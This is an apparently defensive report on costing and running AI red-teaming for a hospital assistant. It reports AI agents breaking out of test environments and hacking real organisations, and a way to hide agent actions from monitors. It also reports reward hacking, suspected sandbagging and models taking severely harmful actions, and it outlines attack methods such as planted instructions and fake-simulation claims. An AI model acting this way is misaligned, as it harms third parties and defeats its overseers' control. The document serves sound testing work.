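Some generators only combine known techniques, while others adapt to the target. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an adaptive generator of the same name, a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. It sends an attempt, reads what the target did and edits the attempt before trying again. The system around it rejects attacks that no real attacker could carry out. The hospital needs a similar check, because a patient can attach a file to a message but can't rewrite the hospital's instructions.

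OpenAI doesn't release GPT-Red, but several simpler tools are free. Microsoft's PyRIT provides components that testers assemble for each job, including connections to the target, converters that translate or re-encode messages, scorers, and a database of results. Anthropic's Petri suits longer conversations. A tester describes a situation in a few sentences, one model plays the user and simulates any tools, and another model scores the transcript. OpenAI's *Red teaming*, a page for software developers, recommends the open tool Promptfoo. The page also warns users of OpenAI's own testing service to submit only what they own or have permission to test.

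### Who finds more

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles, such as getting a chatbot to reveal hidden text. When people used scripts for at least part of a puzzle, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked only by hand.

Much of this difference may come from persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. One script succeeded on its 614th attempt, long after most people would have given up. People also chose whether to write a script, and those who did were probably more skilled. In more than half of the "automated" cases, the person had also worked by hand. Successful manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but few people would bother to automate a puzzle they could solve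 in a minute.

In October 2025 people still seemed to be stronger attackers than software. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with $20,000 in prizes in which people defeated all 40 challenges, and says that people consistently outperform automated methods.

GPT-Red reversed that ranking on at least one set of tasks. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios from Gray Swan's late-2025 contest on planted instructions and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1 in them. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), the software succeeded in 84% of scenarios and the human contestants in 13%. OpenAI ran this comparison itself, and GPT-Red could practise on the target with detailed feedback. Practice seems to matter a great deal. GPT-5.5, which has no special training in attacks, roughly matched the human contestants when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could practise.

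People had also chosen the scenarios and the goals. Wallace and colleagues say that people may still find situations or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss. But software can now invent some attacks too. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack in which planted text imitates the target's own reasoning, and this attack fooled GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time.

People need more attempts per success against a safer model, as in Gray Swan's contests. *IH-Challenge* (2026) reports on 127 paid testers who attacked a small OpenAI model and a version with extra training to resist such attacks. They averaged 33 attempts per task on the original and succeeded in 36% of tasks. On the hardened version, they averaged 52 attempts and succeeded in 12%. That is about 90 attempts per successful task on the original and about 450 on the hardened version. If each attempt took a minute, the time per success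 would rise from an hour and a half to seven and a half hours.

An expert can still reduce the number of attempts software needs. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) built jailbreaks from 67 known techniques, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that one experienced red-teamer had chosen. They counted a combination as successful if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields, such as biology or hacking.

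| Model | Successes among 1,000 random combinations | Successes among 500 chosen by the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert's combinations succeeded 12 times as often as random search on Grok and 26 times as often on Gemini. However, both did best in the same fields, so the expert mostly exploited known weaknesses more efficiently. The zero results apply only to attacks written in advance, because the researchers did not test methods that adapt to the target.

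Software also tends to repeat what has worked. In 2024 OpenAI wrote that automated testers often reused known strategies or produced new attacks that failed. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that new attacks resembled earlier successes 1.28 to 1.57 times as often as expected by chance. Those that did were also about 13 percentage points more likely to succeed, so optimising a generator only for success rate favours repetition. Wallace and colleagues got more variety by training GPT-Red against several targets. A hospital can instead instruct its generator to avoid attacks similar to findings already in the store.

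For a fixed goal with a clear test of success, the best software now probably beats most people. None of these comparisons covered judging whether a fluent reply could injure a chemotherapy patient, or deciding which harms to look for. People still have the advantage in these tasks. The Thai bank's testers, for example, noticed that a chatbot for staff benefits was naming securities. People also write the generator's instructions, and Feffer and colleagues point out that these limit the harms it can find.

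### What the judge's mistakes cost

Suppose the software produces 100,000 outputs, of which 1% are real failures. The judge catches 90% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the other outputs.

| | Real failures | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 1,980 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 97,020 |

More than two thirds of the flags are false, because there are 99 times as many acceptable outputs as real failures. If a person needs three minutes to check each flag, checking all 2,880 takes 144 hours, or 12% of the time the hospital group's testers have for a quarterly round. False alarms take up 99 of those hours. The 100 missed failures would take even longer to find, because checking 1,000 unflagged outputs at random would take 50 hours and turn up about one.

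The judge becomes less useful as the assistant improves. If repairs cut the real failure rate to 0.1%, the judge flags 90 real failures and 1,998 false ones. Finding each real failure then takes about 70 minutes of review, up from less than ten. The share of outputs flagged falls only from 2.88% to 2.09%, so a manager who saw only this figure would think the repairs had hardly worked.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

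real failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In the first example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, which is the correct 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-flag rate. If the team believed that rate was 2.5%, it would estimate a failure rate of only 0.43%.

### How accurate judges are

Timm and colleagues checked their judge against 600 answers labelled by people. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers, close to the rate in the example, but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. The miss rate ranged from 11.4% in hacking to 33% in biology, so a judge that works for one kind of harm may not work for another.

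Other judges do much worse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested three general chat models as judges on 596 labelled answers. They caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. A classifier trained for the task caught 97%, although about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. When Gao surrounded harmful text with harmless phrases, the chat models reversed their verdicts between 57% and 100% of the time. A judge with this weakness could pass a dangerous draft because the draft opens with a polite warning.

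Repeated attempts at the same request make a false flag more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, 100 harmless answers have an 87% chance of producing at least one flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how this can distort a comparison of attacks. The attack that looked most successful generates very many answers, and it came last once the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

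The same study found that four judges were right only slightly more than half the time on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. This suggests that judges are unreliable on difficult cases, but it overstates the problem for ordinary use, because the sample contained only answers another judge had already flagged, which excluded most obvious refusals.

Adding a second judge helps less than it would if the two judges made independent mistakes. If they did, and both had the error rates in the example, requiring both to flag an output would cut the false alarms from 1,980 to about 40 and still catch 810 real failures. But the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often made the same mistakes. When all the others were wrong about an answer, the remaining judge was usually wrong too.

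The hospital doesn't need a language model as the judge for some tests. The made-up phrases in the test charts reveal leaks, and the dummy calendar shows cancelled scans. To check the judge on medical advice, nurses could write 50 dangerous drafts and mix them with the outputs it grades. If the judge catches 45, its true catch rate is probably between 78% and 97%. The nurses should also label some acceptable drafts to measure false flags, and repeat the exercise for each important language and harm.

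### Why agent tests cost more

Model providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. In a chat test, the target reads one message and writes one answer. An agent works in steps and usually rereads all the earlier text at each step. If it starts with b tokens and adds t at every step, it reads a total of s × b + t × s(s − 1)/2 tokens in s steps. Doubling the number of steps in a long task therefore nearly quadruples the number of tokens read.

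The following example assumes a price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. The agent starts with 2,000 tokens, takes 40 steps and adds 1,000 tokens at each step.

| | One chat reply | One agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 2,000 | 860,000 |
| Tokens written | 500 | 12,000 |
| Cost per attempt | 1.35 cents | $2.76 |
| Cost of 12,000 attempts | $162 | $33,120 |

Discounts for rereading the same text can reduce the agent's bill considerably. However, these figures cover only the cost of running the target, which the hospital would pay even if people wrote all the messages. Automation adds the cost of the generator and of a judge that must read 40 steps. An adaptive generator also needs several tries, and *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its software typically needed two to five to succeed against agents that manage customer records. After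 each try, the team may have to restore the test copy's calendar and charts.

Running many chat tests can also become expensive. Timm and colleagues estimate that random search cost about $58 for each successful combination on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Trying all 1,500 combinations with all 360 harmful requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million conversations, so they tried each combination on a few requests first and continued only with the promising combinations. A hospital can use similar screening to find faults cheaply, but it shouldn't treat the combinations it drops early as safe.

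### Recognised tests and shared blind spots

Apollo Research has warned that a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. It may be more careful than usual, which would make it look safer than it is, or less careful because it infers that nobody can get hurt. In Gray Swan's contest on planted instructions, dozens of attacks succeeded by telling the model that it was inside a simulation.

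An automated test is often easy for the AI system to recognise. If every invented patient has a tidy chart, writes in perfect sentences and mentions one alarming symptom, the messages look nothing like real ones. Testers can copy the length, spelling mistakes and routine questions of real messages. They can also check any visible reasoning for mentions of a test, though finding none is weak evidence that the system didn't recognise it.

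A stronger check is to run the system on real inputs without letting it act on them, which *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls shadow mode. The assistant would draft replies to real messages, but nobody would send the drafts, and clinicians would answer the patients as usual. If it handles emergencies noticeably worse in shadow mode than in the test copy, the tests were probably too easy or too obvious.

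Another problem arises when the same model does several jobs. Suppose a model can't identify a fever after chemotherapy as dangerous. As the generator, it won't write about one. As the target, it will draft a reassuring reply, and as the judge it will approve that reply, so the store will contain no sign of a fault.

Developers often reuse models in this way. OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, one of the models it attacks. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Pro generates the scenarios, prepares the test material and tries out the attacks, and the resulting benchmark also tests agents that run on the same model. Using a related model has advantages, since it may be better at finding the target's weaknesses. Others can copy the design in *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which attacks the same target with two generators, one from the target's model family and one from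 a different family.

A hospital could do this with a few hundred messages and keep both generators if they find different faults. It should also choose a judge from a different developer than the target's. Judges from several developers made the same mistakes in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so this won't remove every shared blind spot. Clinicians therefore need to write some cases and grade some answers without seeing the judge's verdict.

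### Which cells go to people, software or both

The choice between people and software depends on whether software can recognise the failure and how much harm the failure could do. Software counts as able to recognise a failure if it can use an exact check, or if its judge has passed the nurses' test for that language and harm.

| Can software recognise the failure? | Could the failure cause serious harm? | Who tests the cell | Example |
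|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Software, with a person checking a sample | The assistant confirms an appointment it cannot see |
| Yes | Yes | Both | The assistant reveals another patient's record |
| No | Yes | People | The assistant misses an emergency in Turkish |
| No | No | People, in the yearly shallow pass | A reply sounds cold |

People should test first in any cell with a new application, language or tool, because nobody yet knows what a failure looks like there. Software can then try hundreds of variations on what people find. In cells that both test, software should make most of the repeated attempts, while people look for approaches it hasn't tried.

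*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation can also make it harder for testers to develop their skills. The group should therefore leave some easy cells to new testers, even where software would be cheaper.

Testing for missed emergencies in Turkish can move from "people" to "both" once clinicians have labelled enough drafts to test an automated judge. It should go back to people alone if the judge fails that test after a change of model.

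## Running a round of tests, from set-up to retest

A round goes through the same steps whether people or software test a cell of the hospital's grid. Ofcom describes four: setting up the team and its goals, attacking, analysing the outputs, and acting on the findings. A longer list is more useful because it names separately the jobs that teams tend to skip.

| Step | What goes wrong | How it shows |
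|---|---|---|
| Write the rules | They name the targets but set no limits | Someone attacks a system that nobody meant to include |
| Build the test copy | It differs from the live system | Faults in the copy don't appear in the live assistant, or the reverse |
| Confirm that it is sealed off | Each party assumes the other has checked | Data leaves the copy, or a stranger complains |
| Run and log | Nobody watches, or the log omits the settings | The team can't tell later which runs a mistake affected |
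| Reproduce | Testers report a fluke | The engineer can't see the fault and closes the report |
| Rate severity | The rating reflects how hard the repair would be | Severe findings become moderate just before a launch |
| Assign an owner | The fault lies between two organisations | Each waits for the other |
| Fix | The repair blocks only one wording | A rephrased attack works |
| Retest | The team accepts the engineer's word | Old faults come back as new findings |
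| Report | The report gives no totals or dates | Readers can't tell how much remains open |

### Writing the rules

The rules for a round should fit on a page or two. They should state the claim, the version of the assistant, who can stop the work, which systems testers may attack and the failure rate the hospital will accept. The first three come from the testing agreement, if there is one. The rules should also require a tester who comes across a real patient's record to stop, make no copy and call a named person.

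Some tests are illegal even if the hospital agrees to them. Ofcom points out that making child sexual abuse material is a crime in Britain, so a company can't test directly whether its model would produce any.

Automated attackers also need rules, because one that can browse, write code or send messages may look for a way to succeed that its operators never considered. In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that their test agents had done this on the open internet.

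### Tests that reached real systems

Models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises run by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills for AI developers. In these exercises, an agent had to find hidden text on a simulated network that should have had no internet connection. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a misconfiguration left the connection open, and neither company knew because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but didn't limit where they could look for the text. In one exercise, the invented target also shared its name with a real company's website.

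The fault went unnoticed for months. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It went through 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August it found a fourth, from January, in records the first search had missed. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not detected the break-ins themselves.

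Other developers had used the same environment. On 4 August OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website during an Irregular exercise, again because an invented target shared its name with a real one. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular traced an incident with a Meta model to the same fault.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the public disclosures to one evaluation scenario, which the company had corrected before the first disclosure. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, unless the two companies mean different things by "scenario". Irregular could have settled the matter by giving a count, but The Record notes that it wrote of "several" cases and "a handful" instead. The Record also quotes a computer scientist, Alan Woodward, who found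 "a lot of marketing spin" in the report.

The other incident that OpenAI disclosed on 4 August took place at AISI, the British institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm.

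Several things had gone wrong at once. OpenAI explains that the instructions named the networks agents could attack and some they could not, but did not cover how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible within its limits. Nothing monitored the runs as they happened. AISI's general security system detected unusual outbound data on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI also admits that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered it quickly enough as models improved.

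OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had a different cause. According to the SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, the agents got out of an isolated environment through a previously unknown flaw in a service for fetching software packages. Checking the environment's settings would probably not have revealed the flaw, so a team also needs a person or a tool to monitor network traffic.

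By contrast, METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

### The pauses and the new controls

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that internal and external evaluations were running again by 31 August. The company had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some remained closed. AISI stopped the related evaluations and, according to Out-Law, cut off all users' access to the tested models the same day. Irregular paused its evaluations too. OpenAI promised to review how it agrees scope, internet access, monitoring and stop conditions with outside testers.

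The new controls correspond closely to the gaps:

| Gap | New control |
|---|---|
| Nobody had checked that the network was closed | Anthropic asks partners to verify the settings before every evaluation |
| Internet access was a routine choice | AISI requires a justification for it each time |
| Instructions described the environment wrongly or set no limits | Anthropic wants limits written as orders ("You should not access the internet") |
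| Some tasks had no permitted solution | Both check that the task is solvable |
| Staff reviewed records afterwards, if at all | Both are adding monitors that can block an action during the run |

Anthropic also asks testers to let the model try to escape before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. If the model succeeds, it has to stop and report the escape.

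An agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old records, the ones that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that everything around it was simulated. AISI's alert came from network traffic, so it didn't depend on the agent's account of its actions.

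None of the organisations has published the cost of this work, but it was extensive. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which a Claude model then reviewed. The search found no further incidents as serious as the four. METR also agreed to investigate for at least eight weeks.

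Some of Anthropic's security spending that year was not prompted by the incidents. In April the company decided that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, and it then moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring. Anthropic says this effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

### Sealing the hospital's test copy

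The message assistant is much less dangerous than an agent built to hack, but the software used to attack it may be quite capable. Once the hospital's engineer has closed off the test copy, she should try to reach an outside website from inside it. The attempt should fail, and somebody should receive an alert. If the attempt fails but nobody receives an alert, the alert system isn't working.

She should repeat this before each round, because a colleague may have since opened a connection to install an update. She should also search the web for the name of every invented clinic, doctor and pharmacy in the test data. Irregular's exercises went wrong partly because nobody had done this.

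Outsiders may also attack the test environment. In March 2026, thieves stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. Anthropic tells its partners to keep such keys outside the environment where the agent runs. The hospital should do the same and set a daily spending limit on each key.

### A test that measures the right thing

A sealed copy can still produce a misleading result. OpenAI's advice for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), starts from the claim a test is meant to support. Each kind of claim needs a different harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory.

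To measure an agent's best performance, evaluators should give it the strongest harness and the largest budget a capable user would plausibly have. To compare two agents, they should give both the same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen beforehand. To test safeguards, they should build the strongest attack that a realistic opponent would have the resources to carry out.

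If the hospital wants to show that the new model misses fewer emergencies than the old one, it is making a comparison, so both models must get the same instructions and test messages. The claim that a patient can't make the assistant reveal another patient's record is about safeguards, so testers should have as many attempts, and as much software, as a determined patient or a criminal might use.

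The budget can greatly change the result. OpenAI cites an AISI test on simulated networks in which a tenfold increase in the text an agent could process improved its performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the limit, so the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a success. If an attack on the hospital's booking agent works once in 50 tries and each try costs $2.76, a success costs about $138. A thief might well pay that for a patient's record, despite the low success rate.

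The evaluator then has to look for things that could distort the score:

- The agent gets credit through a shortcut, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when METR tested it.
- The agent refuses, which hides what it can do.
- It has seen the answers in training or can look them up.
- The task is broken, for example because a file is missing.
- It deliberately does badly. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for this and saw little sign of it in the answers, but in 52% of the samples the model's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test.

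OpenAI treats a broken task as a measurement problem. The July incidents suggest that it is also a containment problem, because an agent that can't finish its task by permitted means may try forbidden ones. The hospital's engineer should therefore complete each agent task herself, within the rules, before the round starts.

Following the advice can also be risky, because an evaluator who wants the strongest credible performance has good reason to open the internet connection and remove the filters, as AISI did. OpenAI also has a stake in the rules for testing its own products, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline with Codex, its coding agent. The requirement to state the claim, harness, budget and checks is still sound, since it lets readers judge whether these choices were fair.

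### Running, logging and reproducing

During the round, the log should record the full sequence of steps in every attempt, the permissions and network settings, and the versions of the model, instructions, filters and judge. SC Media's commentary gives the hypothetical case of an evaluator that discovers three months later that it configured a test wrongly. A customer would want to know whether its runs were affected, but contracts rarely give it the right to an answer.

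Anthropic could search back to January only because it had kept the records. It found the fourth incident about seven months after it happened, so a hospital should probably keep its logs for at least a year. Keeping them that long is easier if the test copy contains only invented patients.

Testers next repeat each suspected failure. Suppose the assistant tells a patient in Turkish that a fever after chemotherapy can wait. The testers send the patient's message 50 times and get a dangerous reply ten times, so the failure rate is about 20%. They then change one detail at a time, such as the language, the position of the fever in the message or the patient's age, to find out what causes the failure.

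Repeating a test can also show that a good result was luck. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the model eventually identified its target as real and stopped the attack. Anthropic first presented this as encouraging. When its researchers re-ran the model from points in the same record, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs.

### Severity and ownership

Severity should depend on what the fault could do, even if somebody prevented the harm this time. In AISI's worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. AISI writes that the outcome in several cases depended on human vigilance, and it counts those cases as serious. Likewise, the fever draft is a severe finding even if a nurse corrected it, because a busier nurse might miss the error.

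The group's severity judge rates the finding without asking how long a repair would take. The product group can dispute the rating in writing, and the record should keep both versions.

Every finding then needs one named owner with a deadline, even if Epic or OpenAI has to make the repair. If the hospital only forwards the report to its suppliers, its staff may not notice that the problem is still there six months later. The owner should be a hospital employee who can switch off Turkish drafts until a repair arrives, and who keeps the finding open until the retest.

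### Fixing and retesting

A repair can be quick and narrow or slow and thorough. Within an hour, an engineer could add a sentence about fever after chemotherapy to the model's instructions, but that wouldn't help a patient who writes that she is "shivering and hot". Sending every message from a chemotherapy patient straight to a nurse takes longer to arrange but doesn't depend on the model's judgement. The hospital can make the quick repair today and the thorough one next month, as long as it keeps the finding open until then.

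Majumdar and colleagues want information to flow both ways between tests of the model and decisions about the whole system. If testers find that the assistant follows instructions hidden in attachments, managers should reconsider whether it needs to read attachments. If managers plan to let it book appointments, they should tell the testers early enough for them to change their priorities. They also warn that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI systems, whose behaviour varies from one attempt to the next. An engineer can usually confirm that a server has the corrected software, but a fix to a model may only make the failure rarer.

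The number of attempts in a retest should depend on how often the fault occurred. If the fever draft failed 20% of the time and the repair had no effect, 14 attempts in a row would be clean only about 4% of the time. For a fault with a 2% failure rate, the team needs about 149 clean attempts for similar confidence. Even then, the result shows only that the repair lowered the failure rate, which could still be as high as 19% after 14 clean attempts.

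Testers should also rephrase the original message and send some ordinary ones. Otherwise, a repair that marks every Turkish message as urgent would pass the retest and overwhelm the nurses within a day.

### Faults that were fixed, came back or stayed open

Published accounts of AI faults seldom cover the retest after a repair. METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August 2026. They found one way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from it and another for coding agents to act with a user's full permissions. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that by 22 October OpenAI had told the evaluators it had patched everything that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this. The hospital would record these findings as fixed but not retested.

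Anthropic retested newer models after its incidents. In a simulated version of one exercise, it found that Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The behaviour has become rarer, at least in simulation, but the finding can't be closed.

Reward hacking, in which a model earns credit without doing the task, has come back repeatedly at Anthropic. The company discovered it late in the training of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and built tools to detect it. In February 2026 it saw the problem again in Mythos Preview and discarded three days of training. In April it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as shortcuts and broken tasks, and reinstated those only after repairs. Human reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms,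 so faulty environments stayed in use longer. A team can watch for such mistakes by having a second person check a sample of the reports it closes as invalid.

### Two government red teams whose findings had little effect

A red team's findings can go unused when nobody has to act on them. An older example is the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which before September 2001 had a red team that tried to get simulated bombs and weapons past airport security. Bogdan Dzakovic, one of the team's leaders, told the 9/11 Commission in 2003 that it succeeded up to 90% of the time. He said that managers ordered the team not to write up its findings or retest the airports with the worst weaknesses, and that the agency began announcing its supposedly secret tests in advance.

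Dzakovic was a whistleblower in dispute with his employer, but the Office of Special Counsel, which handles such complaints, also concluded that the FAA had grossly mismanaged the red team and so endangered the public. Nobody can know whether fixing the problems the team found would have stopped the hijackers, but the FAA had paid for years of tests that did very little to improve safety.

In a March 2020 follow-up to a 2012 audit, the US Defense Department's inspector general found that parts of the department had not consistently fixed the weaknesses that its cyber red teams had reported, and had not always entered the unfixed ones in the plans meant to track them. The inspector general recommended making one organisation responsible for reviewing the teams' reports and ensuring that the department dealt with the problems.

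The hospital group could repeat either failure on a small scale. A manager who cancels a retest to protect a launch date is doing what Dzakovic described. The group would have the Pentagon's problem if it kept reports in a shared folder without owners or deadlines, even if everyone meant well.

### Reporting the round and measuring the repairs

Whoever finds a problem should first tell the people it affects. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on 24 July and notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it was still trying to reach one of them three days later. AISI found its incident on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. A hospital should keep an up-to-date list of contacts at its suppliers and set a deadline, perhaps one working day, for reporting severe findings.

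An early report will often be wrong in places. Anthropic's July account missed the fourth incident and described the problem mainly as an operational failure. The company's later assessment put more weight on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. Publishing early was still right, because it let other companies start searching their own records. The hospital can label its first report preliminary and give a date for the next one.

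The final report should give enough figures to show whether repairs work. Suppose the group's testers record 40 findings in a year:

| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Findings that engineers report as fixed | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Reported fixes that the team retested | 24 of 32 | 75% |
| Retests passed | 21 of 24 | 88% |
| Faults that returned within six months of a passed retest | 2 of 21 | 10% |
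| Findings with a repair that passed and lasted | 19 of 40 | 48% |

A manager could truthfully report that engineers had fixed 80% of the findings, although the team can confirm lasting fixes for fewer than half. Some of the eight fixes that nobody retested probably work too, but the team doesn't know which.

Time to fix can mislead in a similar way. Suppose ten of the findings were severe. Engineers fixed seven, after 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 14 and 20 days, and the other three are still open after 90. The median for the seven is 8 days. Including the open findings raises it to 11.5 days, but it would stay at 11.5 if those three remained open for another year. The report should therefore also list every severe finding that has passed its deadline, with its age and owner.

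A team that reports only simple faults will have short repair times and few recurrences, so the hospital should read these measures alongside coverage and the number of severe findings. It can also ask an outside tester once a year to pick five closed findings and try to reproduce the faults.

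## Costing the programme and funding it for years

The hospital group plans to use three person-years of hand testing a year. The programme also has to cover running the automated tests, checking the answers, maintaining the test copies and repairing the faults, which brings its total cost to two to four times that of the testers alone.

### A budget for 12 applications

Most of the money goes on staff time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put median pay for information security analysts at about $125,000 in May 2024. Adding an assumed 40% for benefits and payroll taxes and dividing by 1,600 working hours gives about $110 an hour. The same calculation gives about $170 an hour for AISI's top pay below senior leadership, which is about $195,000. The low budget uses the first rate for all staff and the high budget uses the second. A nurse would usually cost less than either rate.

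The plan is for testers to make 48,000 attempts by hand each year, at ten an hour. The budget also assumes that software makes ten times as many attempts and that the year's testing produces 40 findings.

| Item | Assumptions (low / high) | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand testing | 4,800 hours | $528,000 | $816,000 |
| Engineer for automated tests | Half-time / full-time | $88,000 | $272,000 |
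| Use of models | 480,000 attempts, all chats / one in ten an agent task | $19,000 | $216,000 |
| Checking answers and rating severity | 1,090 / 3,250 hours | $120,000 | $553,000 |
| Doctors and other subject experts | 192 hours at $150 / 576 hours at $250 | $29,000 | $144,000 |
| Secure test copies | $5,000 / $25,000 per application | $60,000 | $300,000 |
| Bug bounty | 400 hours of checking, plus $10,000 / $40,000 in rewards | $54,000 | $108,000 |
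| Coordination | Half-time / full-time | $88,000 | $272,000 |
| Repairs and retests | 20 / 100 hours per finding | $88,000 | $680,000 |
| **Total** | | **$1,074,000** | **$3,361,000** |

The model prices come from the earlier example, in which a chat reply cost 1.35 cents and an agent task $2.76. The budget uses three times the first figure and one and a half times the second, to cover the generator and the judge. The $40,000 in rewards matches the prize money in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. The experts' rates, the price of a test copy and the hours per repair are assumptions, which the group should replace with its own figures after the first round.

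Checking takes long because the software produces many answers. If the judge flags 2.88% of 480,000 outputs, as in the earlier example, a person who spends three minutes on each flag needs 691 hours. The low budget also pays for a second reading of a tenth of the hand-tested answers, while the high budget pays for a second reading of all of them. Both budgets include four hours per finding for the severity judge.

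The programme needs between 5.6 and 10 person-years, of which only three are manual testing. A manager who hires three testers and nobody else will soon find them spending half their time on coordination and paperwork. The totals leave out office space, recruitment and any repairs that Epic and OpenAI make at their own expense.

### What the total depends on

Some assumptions matter much more than others. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest of the low budget alone:

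| Change to the low budget | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| Testers make 5 attempts an hour instead of 10 | $528,000 |
| Staff cost $170 an hour instead of $110 | $521,000 |
| A repair takes 100 hours instead of 20 | $352,000 |
| A test copy costs $25,000 instead of $5,000 | $240,000 |
| A second person reads every hand-tested answer | $238,000 |
| One automated attempt in ten is an agent task | $197,000 |

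The choice of cells has the largest effect on cost. Testing all 384 by hand every quarter would cost between $5.1 million and $7.8 million for the testers alone. The testers' pace has the next largest effect, slightly ahead of their pay, so the group should time its testers in the first round before it asks for a full year's money.

The group can save money most safely by testing fewer cells or running fewer rounds, and publishing the lower coverage. Cutting the repair budget would save up to $680,000, but the hospital would then be paying to find faults that it doesn't fix.

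Each finding will cost more as the assistant gets safer, as in Gray Swan's contests. The low budget comes to about $27,000 per finding at 40 findings a year, and about $51,000 at 20. A finance director who judges the red team by cost per finding will cut its budget just as its repairs start to work.

### What changes for a developer or a country

A developer can spread its costs over every customer, but its repairs can be much more expensive than a hospital's. The developer may have to retrain a model, while the hospital can route messages to a nurse. The developer also has to test for misuse by people who would never attack a hospital's assistant.

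The largest published sum for this sort of work comes from Anthropic's partnership with Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in "building capacity in this area". Spread evenly, that is $200 million a year from each, about 60 times the hospital group's high budget. The partnership also covers assessments of whether models behave as intended, so the sum isn't a price for red-teaming alone, and Accenture describes its share more loosely, as investment in AI safety. Neither company has said how many testers the money will pay for.

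Developers' launch dates also raise the cost of outside testing. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra, but SecureBio got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators use, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. To fit 20 days of work into four, an evaluator would need five times as many people, all free in the same week, and would have to pay them between launches. SecureBio reduced the scope of its tests instead. Developers could lower the cost of outside testing, without spending anything themselves, by giving evaluators more notice.

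A national team of ten people, testing by hand the products most hospitals use, would cost $2.7 million a year at the higher rate. If the programme's other costs scale up in proportion from the hospital group's, and suppliers pay for repairs, the total would be roughly $5 million to $9 million a year. That is at most about a tenth of AISI's annual budget, but at least half of CAISI's regular $10 million. Each hospital would still need a budget for its own testing, but a smaller one.

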